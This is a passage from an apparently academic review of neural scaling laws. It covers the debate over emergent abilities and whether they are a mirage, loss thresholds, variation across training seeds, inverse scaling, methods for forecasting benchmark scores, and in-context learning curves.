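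Where the theories do conflict, researchers can compare what else they imply. For example, if the exponent comes from the structure of the data, different text should give a different exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead proposes that exponents are fixed and that changes in text or network design affect only the coefficients, such as A and B. This is the kind of claim Batterman and Rice have in mind, that most details make no difference to the pattern.

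Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on real text and on artificial text of increasing complexity. The size exponent was 0.98 for text generated using only how often each token follows another, 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for both text from a two-layer transformer and real text. The data exponent changed much less, from 0.55 to 0.41. The text therefore seems to affect the size exponent, which is evidence against fixed exponents, at least in small networks. But the training method may affect it too. The exponent for real text was 0.35 when the initial weights and learning rates were set in a more conventional way and some other changes were made, which is hard to explain if the text alone determines the exponent.

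The objection is therefore a good reason not to accept a theory just because it predicts a power law, or even roughly the right exponent. Published size exponents for language range from 0.076 to 0.50 depending on the floor and the training method, so a theory can easily match a published value. But the objection doesn't show that the question has no answer. Measuring the dimension of the data, comparing the size and data exponents, and changing the text have each produced results that at least one theory struggles to explain.

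### Falling loss and new abilities

Even a correct theory of the curve would leave most of a model's behavior unexplained, because loss is an average over every token. Kaplan and colleagues made this point in 2020 with a comparison to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies are behind it. Hoffmann's formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.06 below Gopher's, but Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. No one could have calculated that gain from the formula. Later successes, such as OpenAI's advance forecast of GPT-4's loss, have the same limitation.

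Of these theories, the skills theory comes closest to covering abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast when a skill will appear if they knew how often it helps predict the training text. But nobody has a list of the skills in real text or their frequencies, and the theory may be wrong that skills are separate.

Rare abilities are the hardest to detect from average loss. Suppose a model learns a kind of arithmetic that matters for one token in 10,000, and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero. Its overall loss falls by 0.0005, about a hundredth of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. On a plot of loss against compute, this model and an otherwise identical model without the ability would appear at almost the same point.

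## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Loss falls smoothly with scale, but scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

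### The plots of 2022

The main plots in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" show scores on one task against training compute, on a logarithmic scale. Each point is a separate model, usually tested with a few worked examples in the prompt. In eight of these plots, covering five families of models, scores stay flat and then rise as compute increases. On a test of three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla did much better. Scores also jumped on unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

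Wei and colleagues also sorted by hand the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a test suite to which many researchers contributed. They labeled 67 tasks as emergent and found another 45 on which no model beat guessing.

GPT-3 failed a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. PaLM, a later Google model with the same basic design, passed at 540 billion parameters, which seemed to show that greater scale could fix the problem without a new design.

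Some points on these plots are so far apart that a steady climb in scores would look the same as a sudden jump. Gopher's two largest versions had 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the larger one used 43 times as much training compute. For Chinchilla, the factor was 66. The scale at which an ability appeared also differed between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat guessing, while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, despite having more parameters and using more compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data might be one reason, and they did not claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

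### Ten tokens in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability p^n. If L is the loss per token on the answer, then p = e^(−L) and the score is e^(−nL), so halving the loss changes the score to its square root. The table shows the scores for ten-token answers if the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

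| Relative model size | Loss per token | p | Answers fully right (p^10) | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 3% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 42% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 65% | 0.4 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would most likely score zero and look wholly incapable. Someone who tested only the first and fourth models would then see a jump from zero to 42 percent, although the last column shows no such jump.

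This calculation assumes that the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Often the program takes the most probable token instead, and a correct token with a probability of 0.28 might rank first or third. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often the correct token ranks first in 24 models. The negative logarithm of that share also fell as a power of model size, so the same S-shaped curve follows.

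Independence is a bigger assumption, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it is false. A model that got half of its answers entirely right and half entirely wrong would have a p of 0.5 but would score 50 percent, not the 0.1 percent in the table.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the idea on the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, performance on longer answers jumped with model size. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, performance improved gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance would predict. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n implies. This last result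 is the best evidence of the three, because the prediction could easily have failed. However, four models, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two, are too few to establish that a curve is smooth.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines which scoring rules produced the jumps on BIG-Bench, mostly using published scores. More than 92 percent of the hand-labeled cases involved one of two rules. Exact match gives no credit for a partly correct answer, and multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. That share would be weaker evidence against the two rules if most tasks used them anyway, but many BIG-Bench tasks are scored under several rules. LaMDA's outputs were available, so the paper also rescored them with the Brier score, a squared error on the model's probabilities, in place of multiple-choice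 grade, and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, they deliberately produced sudden jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. In one set of networks that compressed and reconstructed small photographs, the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This proves that a scoring rule can create a jump, but it doesn't prove that this is what happened in language models.

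"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" states that language models may still have emergent abilities. But Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an interview with Stanford HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

### When only the whole answer will do

However, people often need the whole answer to be correct. An invoice total with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong, and a program with one bad token may not run. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail score but gradually under a finer one. The change is real for users whether or not it is called emergent. If the p^n argument is correct, the change is also predictable. Researchers could test this by measuring p in small models, extrapolating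 it to a larger model, raising that value to the power n, and publishing the expected score before training the larger model.

Wei and colleagues had already looked at the loss on six of the LaMDA tasks. Loss improved even in models that scored no better than guessing, which fits the idea of hidden progress. But on three tasks in which models wrote out an answer, the loss curve also bent where the score rose sharply, which a smoothly changing p does not explain. The jumps also persisted under scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which BLEU and ROUGE are also very sensitive to small changes in p.

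Multiple-choice questions are harder to fit to the formula, because the answer can be a single token, and p^1 is p. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a threshold can still produce a jump, using a simple model in which the score is the share of cases where a smoothly changing quantity exceeds a cutoff. But the jump will be sharp only if most questions cross the cutoff at about the same scale. If some are much easier than others, the score will rise gradually.

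### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes had nearly the same scores when they had the same loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four benchmarks were two sets of exams and two versions of a set of math word problems. On these, all three models scored about as well as guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

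On the exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. The Brier score fell before the threshold, but they argue that this isn't progress. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so a score can fall from 1.5 to 0.75 without any gain in knowledge. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and no model had one before the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer's LaMDA plots have the same problem and that only the largest model did better than chance, but this depends on their guess about how Schaeffer's team scaled the scores.

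So changing the metric does not remove every threshold. But Du and colleagues found a sudden start followed by a gradual climb, not a sudden leap to competence. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, since both affect the loss.

It is also unclear whether low loss causes the ability or only predicts it, like Woodward's barometer. Researchers could test this by training models on text with the exam-like material removed. If scores still started to rise at a loss of 2.2, low loss would seem to be the cause. If the threshold moved, loss was probably a proxy for how much the model had learned from the relevant passages, which make up a small part of the average loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as they are trained on the same data. The need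 for the same data suggests that the barometer comparison is at least partly right.

### The same model trained many times

Most scaling plots show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly solved the longer sums and one that mostly failed.

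Suppose 10 percent of training runs succeed at one model size, 50 percent at the next and 90 percent at the largest. A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see the smallest fail and the largest succeed, with the middle one going either way, so the plotted results will show a jump. The average over many runs would rise steadily. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the most common score, which jumped at a certain size, with the average score and the share of successful runs, which changed more gradually. In a similar counting task, some random seeds produced an abrupt curve and others a nearly straight one.

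An experiment can distinguish this explanation from the p^n one. If the scoring rule creates the jump, results from repeated training runs at one model size should cluster around a single value on a continuous measure. They should form two clusters if the model learns the method in some runs and not in others. Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in each sum, and still found two clusters.

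They also tried a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they randomized its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mixture, some of the models scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required form, and the others scored 25 percent or more. The models also split into two groups by loss on the questions, but not by loss on the training text. When the team used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every model scored at about the level of guessing or better. The differences between runs are real, but on MMLU they mostly concern whether the model had learned to answer multiple-choice questions at all. Partly randomized models also may not behave like ones trained separately from scratch.

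In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit either of two rules. Most runs with six-layer networks learned the correct English rule and scored 100 percent on sentences where the two rules give different answers, while some learned the other rule and scored zero. More precise scoring would still show two separate groups.

This result is hard to use for large models. Developers can't afford 80 full training runs, so they would have to forecast both the chance that a model acquires the ability and how well it performs if it does.

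Success in the addition experiment depended on depth as well as luck. One-layer networks never solved the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task with a similar minimum number of layers and presents it as a strong counterargument to the mirage view. The counterargument holds for that task, because a shallower network cannot carry out the necessary steps. But depth is unlikely to explain the threshold Du and colleagues found, because their 24-layer and 58-layer models started to improve at the same loss.

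### Claims that no result could contradict

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims that people often confuse. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law in compute. It would be false if loss stopped falling or followed a different curve. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result can refute the strong hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. If a larger model shows nothing new, a believer can always say that the next one will. They consider the weak hypothesis testable but uninteresting by itself, since people care about lower loss mainly because they expect it to bring new abilities.

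Their logic is right, and the definition of emergence makes the problem worse. If an ability must be unpredictable to count as emergent, correctly predicting it shows that it wasn't emergent. The list of 45 BIG-Bench tasks that no model could do has the same weakness. Wei and colleagues called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but they didn't say at what scale any of the abilities would emerge and allowed that some might never do so. Later models can write Python programs, which was one of the tasks on the list, but a failure would not have contradicted what Wei and colleagues wrote.

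They are too generous to the weak hypothesis, though. It holds only for well-tuned models, so a defender can blame a bad result on poor tuning, sometimes correctly. Lourie and colleagues trained models with between 4 and 34 million parameters under many different settings. When they took the best of 4 or 16 settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. The law became visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256, so a skeptic who stopped at 16 would have wrongly rejected it.

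Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are also too pessimistic about abilities, since some forecasters had already made claims that could fail. In August 2021, forecasters in a contest organized by Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, would be 12.7 percent at the end of June 2022. It was 50.3 percent. For MMLU they predicted 57.1 percent, but Chinchilla had reached 67.5 percent. These forecasts were badly wrong, whereas Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say the strong hypothesis can never turn out wrong. But the forecasts were about what the whole field would achieve by a date, using any method, so they did not test what scale alone would do.

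The loss threshold comes closer to a testable prediction, such as "On this training text, exam scores will stay at the level of guessing until loss falls to 2.2." This specifies the ability, the measure and the point of change, so results from a single new model could contradict it. But Du and colleagues identified the threshold from results they already had, and they warn that larger models may have no further thresholds. Researchers have since developed methods for forecasting a large model's score even when every small model gets zero. These forecasts may well fail, since Lourie and colleagues cite a study in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably.

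So the objection applies to the strong hypothesis as people usually state it, but researchers could state it in a way that avoids the objection. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves recommend that researchers register their predictions and scoring rules in advance. They also warn that a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a model. Registration would not solve this problem, because a precise forecast of a score could come true without showing that the model had acquired the ability the test is named after.

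### What the word names

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks that the arguments over metrics and loss thresholds overlook what makes an ability emergent. He considers an ability emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and arises from many simple units acting together, as in other complex systems. That may be true, but it applies to every ability a network has, including those whose scores rise smoothly from the start, so it can't explain why one score turns upward at 13 billion parameters and another never does.

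Wei and colleagues use "emergence" to describe a shape on a plot, which can have several causes. The scoring rule probably accounts for much of it in GPT-3's arithmetic. A minimum depth and differences between seeds account for it in Zhao's addition networks. The cause of the threshold at a loss of 2.2 is unknown. Saying that a model can add because addition emerged uses an effect to explain its own instances, which Cummins objected to in psychology.

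The p^n argument also does not explain p itself. It only derives the shape of one curve from another, and p^n would look the same whether GPT-3 got its digits right by carrying correctly or by recalling similar sums from its training text. To tell which it did, researchers have to look inside the network, as they have done for some small networks that suddenly begin to generalize.

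## Forecasting benchmark scores from smaller models

If developers could forecast a model's test scores from much smaller models, they would know roughly what the model could do before paying to train it. In a well-known attempt described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained small models in much the same way as GPT-4, fitted curves to their results, and extended the curves to forecast GPT-4's loss and some of its coding scores.

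### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss with the formula L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is a floor on the loss. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The forecast was very accurate, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI kept the amount of compute secret and published only a plot in which GPT-4's compute equals 1.

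The coding forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the problem's tests. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

average of −log(pass rate) = α/C^k

Suppose the negative natural log of a small model's pass rate averages 2.30, equivalent to a pass rate of 10 percent, and a model with ten times the compute averages 1.61, equivalent to 20 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the average by 0.7. A model with a thousand times more compute than the second should average 0.55, equivalent to a pass rate of 58 percent.

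OpenAI registered its coding forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the small models did on them. The published plot shows the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

Leaving out the hardest problems limits what this success shows. The formula requires pass rates from several small models, so it can't cover problems they never solve, and solving one of those would reveal a new ability. The forecast was also of the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the average pass rate that people usually quote. If a model passes one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, its average pass rate is 50 percent, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent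 of 30 percent. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives no forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67 percent.

A derivation in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) may explain the formula's shape. It assumes that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power of model size N, with the same exponent for every token and no floor. The token probabilities multiply, as in the p^n argument about sudden jumps, so the pass rate is e^(−c/N^α). This matches OpenAI's formula with model size in place of compute. But the derivation also assumes that one way of writing the answer is much more probable than any other, which seems unlikely for programs, since many programs can pass the same tests.

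The fitted constants also depend on how researchers run the test. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used a similar formula for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Both the exponent and the coefficient grew with the number of attempts, the coefficient by about four orders of magnitude.

### Trends that reverse

GPT-4 also did well on Hindsight Neglect, a task at which larger models had been getting worse. In this task, a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt begins with solved examples in which the good bets won and the bad bets lost, but the last bet breaks the pattern. It might have a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5, and happen to win. Taking it was a mistake, but a model that has learned from the examples to judge by the outcome will say it was right. *Agentic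 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models before GPT-4 started at about the level of guessing and fell below it at around 10^22 operations of training compute.

The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won prizes. The organizers tested the tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that spanned five orders of magnitude in compute. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time.

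Many of these declines reversed in a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the contest. Scores fell and then rose again at the largest size on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. Even where scores recovered, the largest model was often no better than the smallest.

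Wei, Kim and their colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier one that leads to the wrong answer. For example, one task asks models to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". A small model can't handle the question and guesses. A medium-sized model knows that beagles are dogs but misses the "not", so it does worse than guessing. A large model accounts for the "not".

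This explains how a score can fall while a model is improving. It also implies that showing a model the real task should help, and adding one solved example to the prompt turned all four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat curves. This result supports the account only modestly, because solved examples help on many tasks. The account is weaker as a forecast because it gives no model size at which scores should recover, so a falling score could either recover or keep falling.

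Recovery on one task also doesn't reliably predict recovery on another. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 was almost perfect on a logic task where most model families had fallen from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero as they grew. But on Memo Trap, where models must write a familiar saying with a changed ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy", GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. On a test where models had to copy text containing instructions without following those instructions, they improved up to about 10^21 operations and then got worse, apparently because larger models were better at following instructions, including the ones they should have ignored.

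Researchers still find that larger models sometimes score lower than smaller ones, mostly on small parts of benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of each benchmark, on which larger models did worse. Small models averaged 66.1 percent on these problems and large ones 41.5 percent, but some of that gap comes from selecting problems on which large models had done badly. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports declines in a minority of comparisons between models that handle both images and text, and some of these declines persisted when both models reasoned step by step.

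A decline with model size is also weak evidence of how adding compute in other ways affects performance. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models hardly got worse at the contest's tasks when they reasoned for longer, but did get worse at some newly designed tasks.

### From loss to score

Many forecasters have first predicted a loss from compute and then converted it into a benchmark score with a second curve, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The second curve is often S-shaped. Meta used this method for Llama 3, predicting the loss on the correct answers to the test questions.

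Both steps add error, and the second can magnify errors from the first. Judging by the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, a 1 percent error in the forecast loss could shift the forecast MMLU score by more than 2 points. The second curve is also hard to fit if all the small models have low scores, because they provide no data on its upper part.

Scoring multiple-choice tests obscures much of the relationship between compute and model performance. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual questions through each stage of scoring for five model families. The scoring program takes the probability the model gives each option out of all possible text, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and marks the answer correct if the right option has the highest probability. On ARC-Challenge,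 a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right option was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. After rescaling, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40 percent, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

The reason is that rescaling makes the result depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too. If the right option has a probability of 0.4, it ranks first when the other three get 0.2 each, but not when one of them gets 0.6. The table shows how a larger model could get a question wrong that a smaller one got right, even though the larger model gives the right option five times the probability.

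| Probability out of all possible text | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Most probable wrong option | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Other two options together | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Right option's share of the four | 50% | 33% |
| Marked | Right | Wrong |

The loss on the right option falls from 3.9 to 2.3, so even a perfect forecast of that loss could miss the change in the answer. The right option and the most probable wrong option can both become more probable because the larger model gives less probability to text that isn't one of the options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the right and wrong options usually became more probable together, but for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

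The Brier score, which Schaeffer's 2023 paper on emergence used to smooth out jumps, doesn't solve this problem because it also depends on the wrong options. The account also implies that if the prompt doesn't list the options, replacing the wrong ones with more plausible wrong ones should lower accuracy without changing the probability of the right one.

These correlations are for single questions, but a benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't necessarily cancel out, because accuracy depends on which option gets the highest probability, not on the average probability of the wrong options. The best way to find out how smooth the averages are is to look at benchmark scores directly.

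### How often the trends hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, checking whether each score rose linearly with a transformed version of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39 percent) came close to a linear rise. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

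The trend could also depend on which text researchers used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another collection of web text, followed the same trend when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text reversed which models seemed better.

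Lourie and colleagues then compared two studies that shared ten tasks. The trends differed on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies used different numbers of answer options, which should matter if wrong options are the problem, but they differed in other ways too. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

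The 39 percent figure is therefore not the chance that a forecast will succeed. Some tasks would probably look more regular with more models or a different formula. But a forecaster with only small models may not be able to tell an irregular task from one that needs more data.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got better results by skipping the loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, mostly on one mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

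−log(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to models with up to 6 × 10^21 operations of compute and forecast models with up to 6.7 times more. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In a direct comparison, the error was about a third of that from the two-step methods.

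These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate by a factor of only 6.7, compared with 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast. Krajewski's team also fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it again covers only abilities that small models already show. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. The formula doesn't predict this failure because A and α describe one training mixture and have to be fitted again for a new one.

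The formula resembles OpenAI's, but the derivation from token losses does not apply to it. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates. If every problem follows a power law with the same exponent, that average does too. Krajewski and colleagues instead took the logarithm of the average score. Even if the pass rate on each problem follows the formula, the average generally does not. They describe their claims as empirical and say they have no mechanistic account of the formula.

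### Giving small models hints

A score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes making a benchmark easier by controlled amounts until small models can score above zero. One method puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. Another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. In the third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token.

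They then fitted a single S-shaped curve to compute C and hint level H. Leaving out the constants for its floor and ceiling, it is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃

Comparing models at the same hint level shows how much compute helps, and comparing hint levels for the same model shows how much hints help. The formula assumes that these two effects add up in z. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the ordinary benchmark.

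The main test used Delphi, a family of open models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The largest scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K. The third method forecast that score to within 3 points using models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points off after adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute. Across several families and three benchmarks, hints lowered the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models forecast nearly 100 percent for a model that scored 12, while the forecast with hints was 3 points off.

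The models already existed, so none of these forecasts was published before the result. The forecasts also needed repeated training runs. With the third method, Van Adrichem and colleagues had an average error for Delphi of 3.3 points when they averaged over three runs at most levels of compute, and 10.2 points with one run at each level. The two simpler methods tended to miss in opposite directions when extrapolating more than tenfold, so the average of their forecasts did well partly because the errors canceled. All three methods need a worked solution to each problem, so they cannot forecast scores on problems no one has solved.

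Even so, this formula implies more about interventions than the others do, because researchers control both compute and hints. It implies that a given increase in hints has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, whether a model scores 20 percent or 60. The measurements roughly fit this for some families and methods, but not all. Nobody has explained why the factor should be the same at every score.

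### Forecasting without a formula

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called NeuNeu, with 19.5 million parameters, to forecast benchmark scores. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given a new model's benchmark scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities that model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, NeuNeu forecasts the scores for the rest of the run.

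On 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that convert loss to score, even though the curves were given the true future loss. NeuNeu also did better on larger models, including one that was only partly a transformer, and on tasks that weren't in its training data. The comparison isn't entirely even, however, because NeuNeu was given the new model's early scores and the curves used only its loss. Hu and colleagues found that a version of the network given only the early scores achieved about 90 percent of the improvement.

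Unlike OpenAI's formula, NeuNeu can only forecast how a training run that has already started will continue. Its success therefore doesn't show that a network could have forecast GPT-4 from models a thousand times smaller.

A formula can also become flexible enough to resemble such a network. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose one that covers model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate, with extra terms for bends and reversals. They report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier formulas. They chose many of its terms to reproduce shapes they had seen in experiments, so fitting those shapes doesn't explain them.

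A formula may explain benchmark scores even if a neural network predicts them more accurately without one. Newton's theory would still explain the planets' orbits if a network trained on old observations predicted them more accurately. But Newton's theory has support beyond its predictions, which most formulas for benchmark scores lack. Accurate forecasts alone don't show that a formula explains the scores, because NeuNeu forecasts at least as well and nobody would call its output an explanation.

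A good forecast is weak evidence that benchmark scores really follow the formula behind it, because different formulas can forecast well. Krajewski's team compared their two-constant formula with a more flexible one that has six constants, and each did better on six of the 12 benchmarks. S-shaped curves, such as the one used with hints, have also made good forecasts, but they differ from Krajewski's formula at larger scales. If a score rises from 20 to 50 percent with ten times more compute, Krajewski's formula gives 74 percent after another factor of ten and 88 percent after one more, while a plain S-shaped curve gives 80 and 94 percent.

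Developers can still use the formulas to predict the effects of some interventions, such as how much a score would rise with ten times more compute and the same training method. By Woodward's standard, this makes the formulas a limited explanation of why one model in a family scores higher than another. They don't cover changes to the training data or describe how any model solves a problem. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for better formulas by studying what NeuNeu has learned about training runs, which would mean explaining one neural network's behavior in order to predict another's.

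## In-context learning curves and induction heads

Benchmark scores rise with training, but a trained model also improves within a single prompt, through in-context learning. It predicts later tokens in a document better than earlier ones, and it often gets more questions right when the prompt contains more solved examples. Researchers have three competing kinds of explanation for these improvements: curves fitted to them, model components that seem to produce them, and derivations from what an ideal learner would do.

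### The curves and their formulas

A common measure of in-context learning compares the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that the later token's loss was about 0.4 lower in the models studied, so they typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Cagnetta and colleagues measured a power law for context, which implies that doubling the context in TinyStories removes about a fifth of the uncertainty that more context could still remove.

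Accuracy does not always rise with the number of examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports a model whose accuracy rose at every step from 8 to 1,024 examples, but OpenAI's o3-mini gained less than 2 percent between 8 and 512, and its accuracy fell after 64. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B was the best of the tested models on one language task with 4 examples and the worst with 128.

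Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four formulas for the effect of n examples. Three are general-purpose curves:

- power law: C·n^(−α) + F
- bounded power law: C·(1 + n/m)^(−α) + F
- logistic: C/(1 + (n/m)^(−α)) + F

The constants C, F, m and α have no meaning beyond the curve's height, position and steepness. The fourth formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. It treats the model as unsure whether the prompt shows a particular task or something else:

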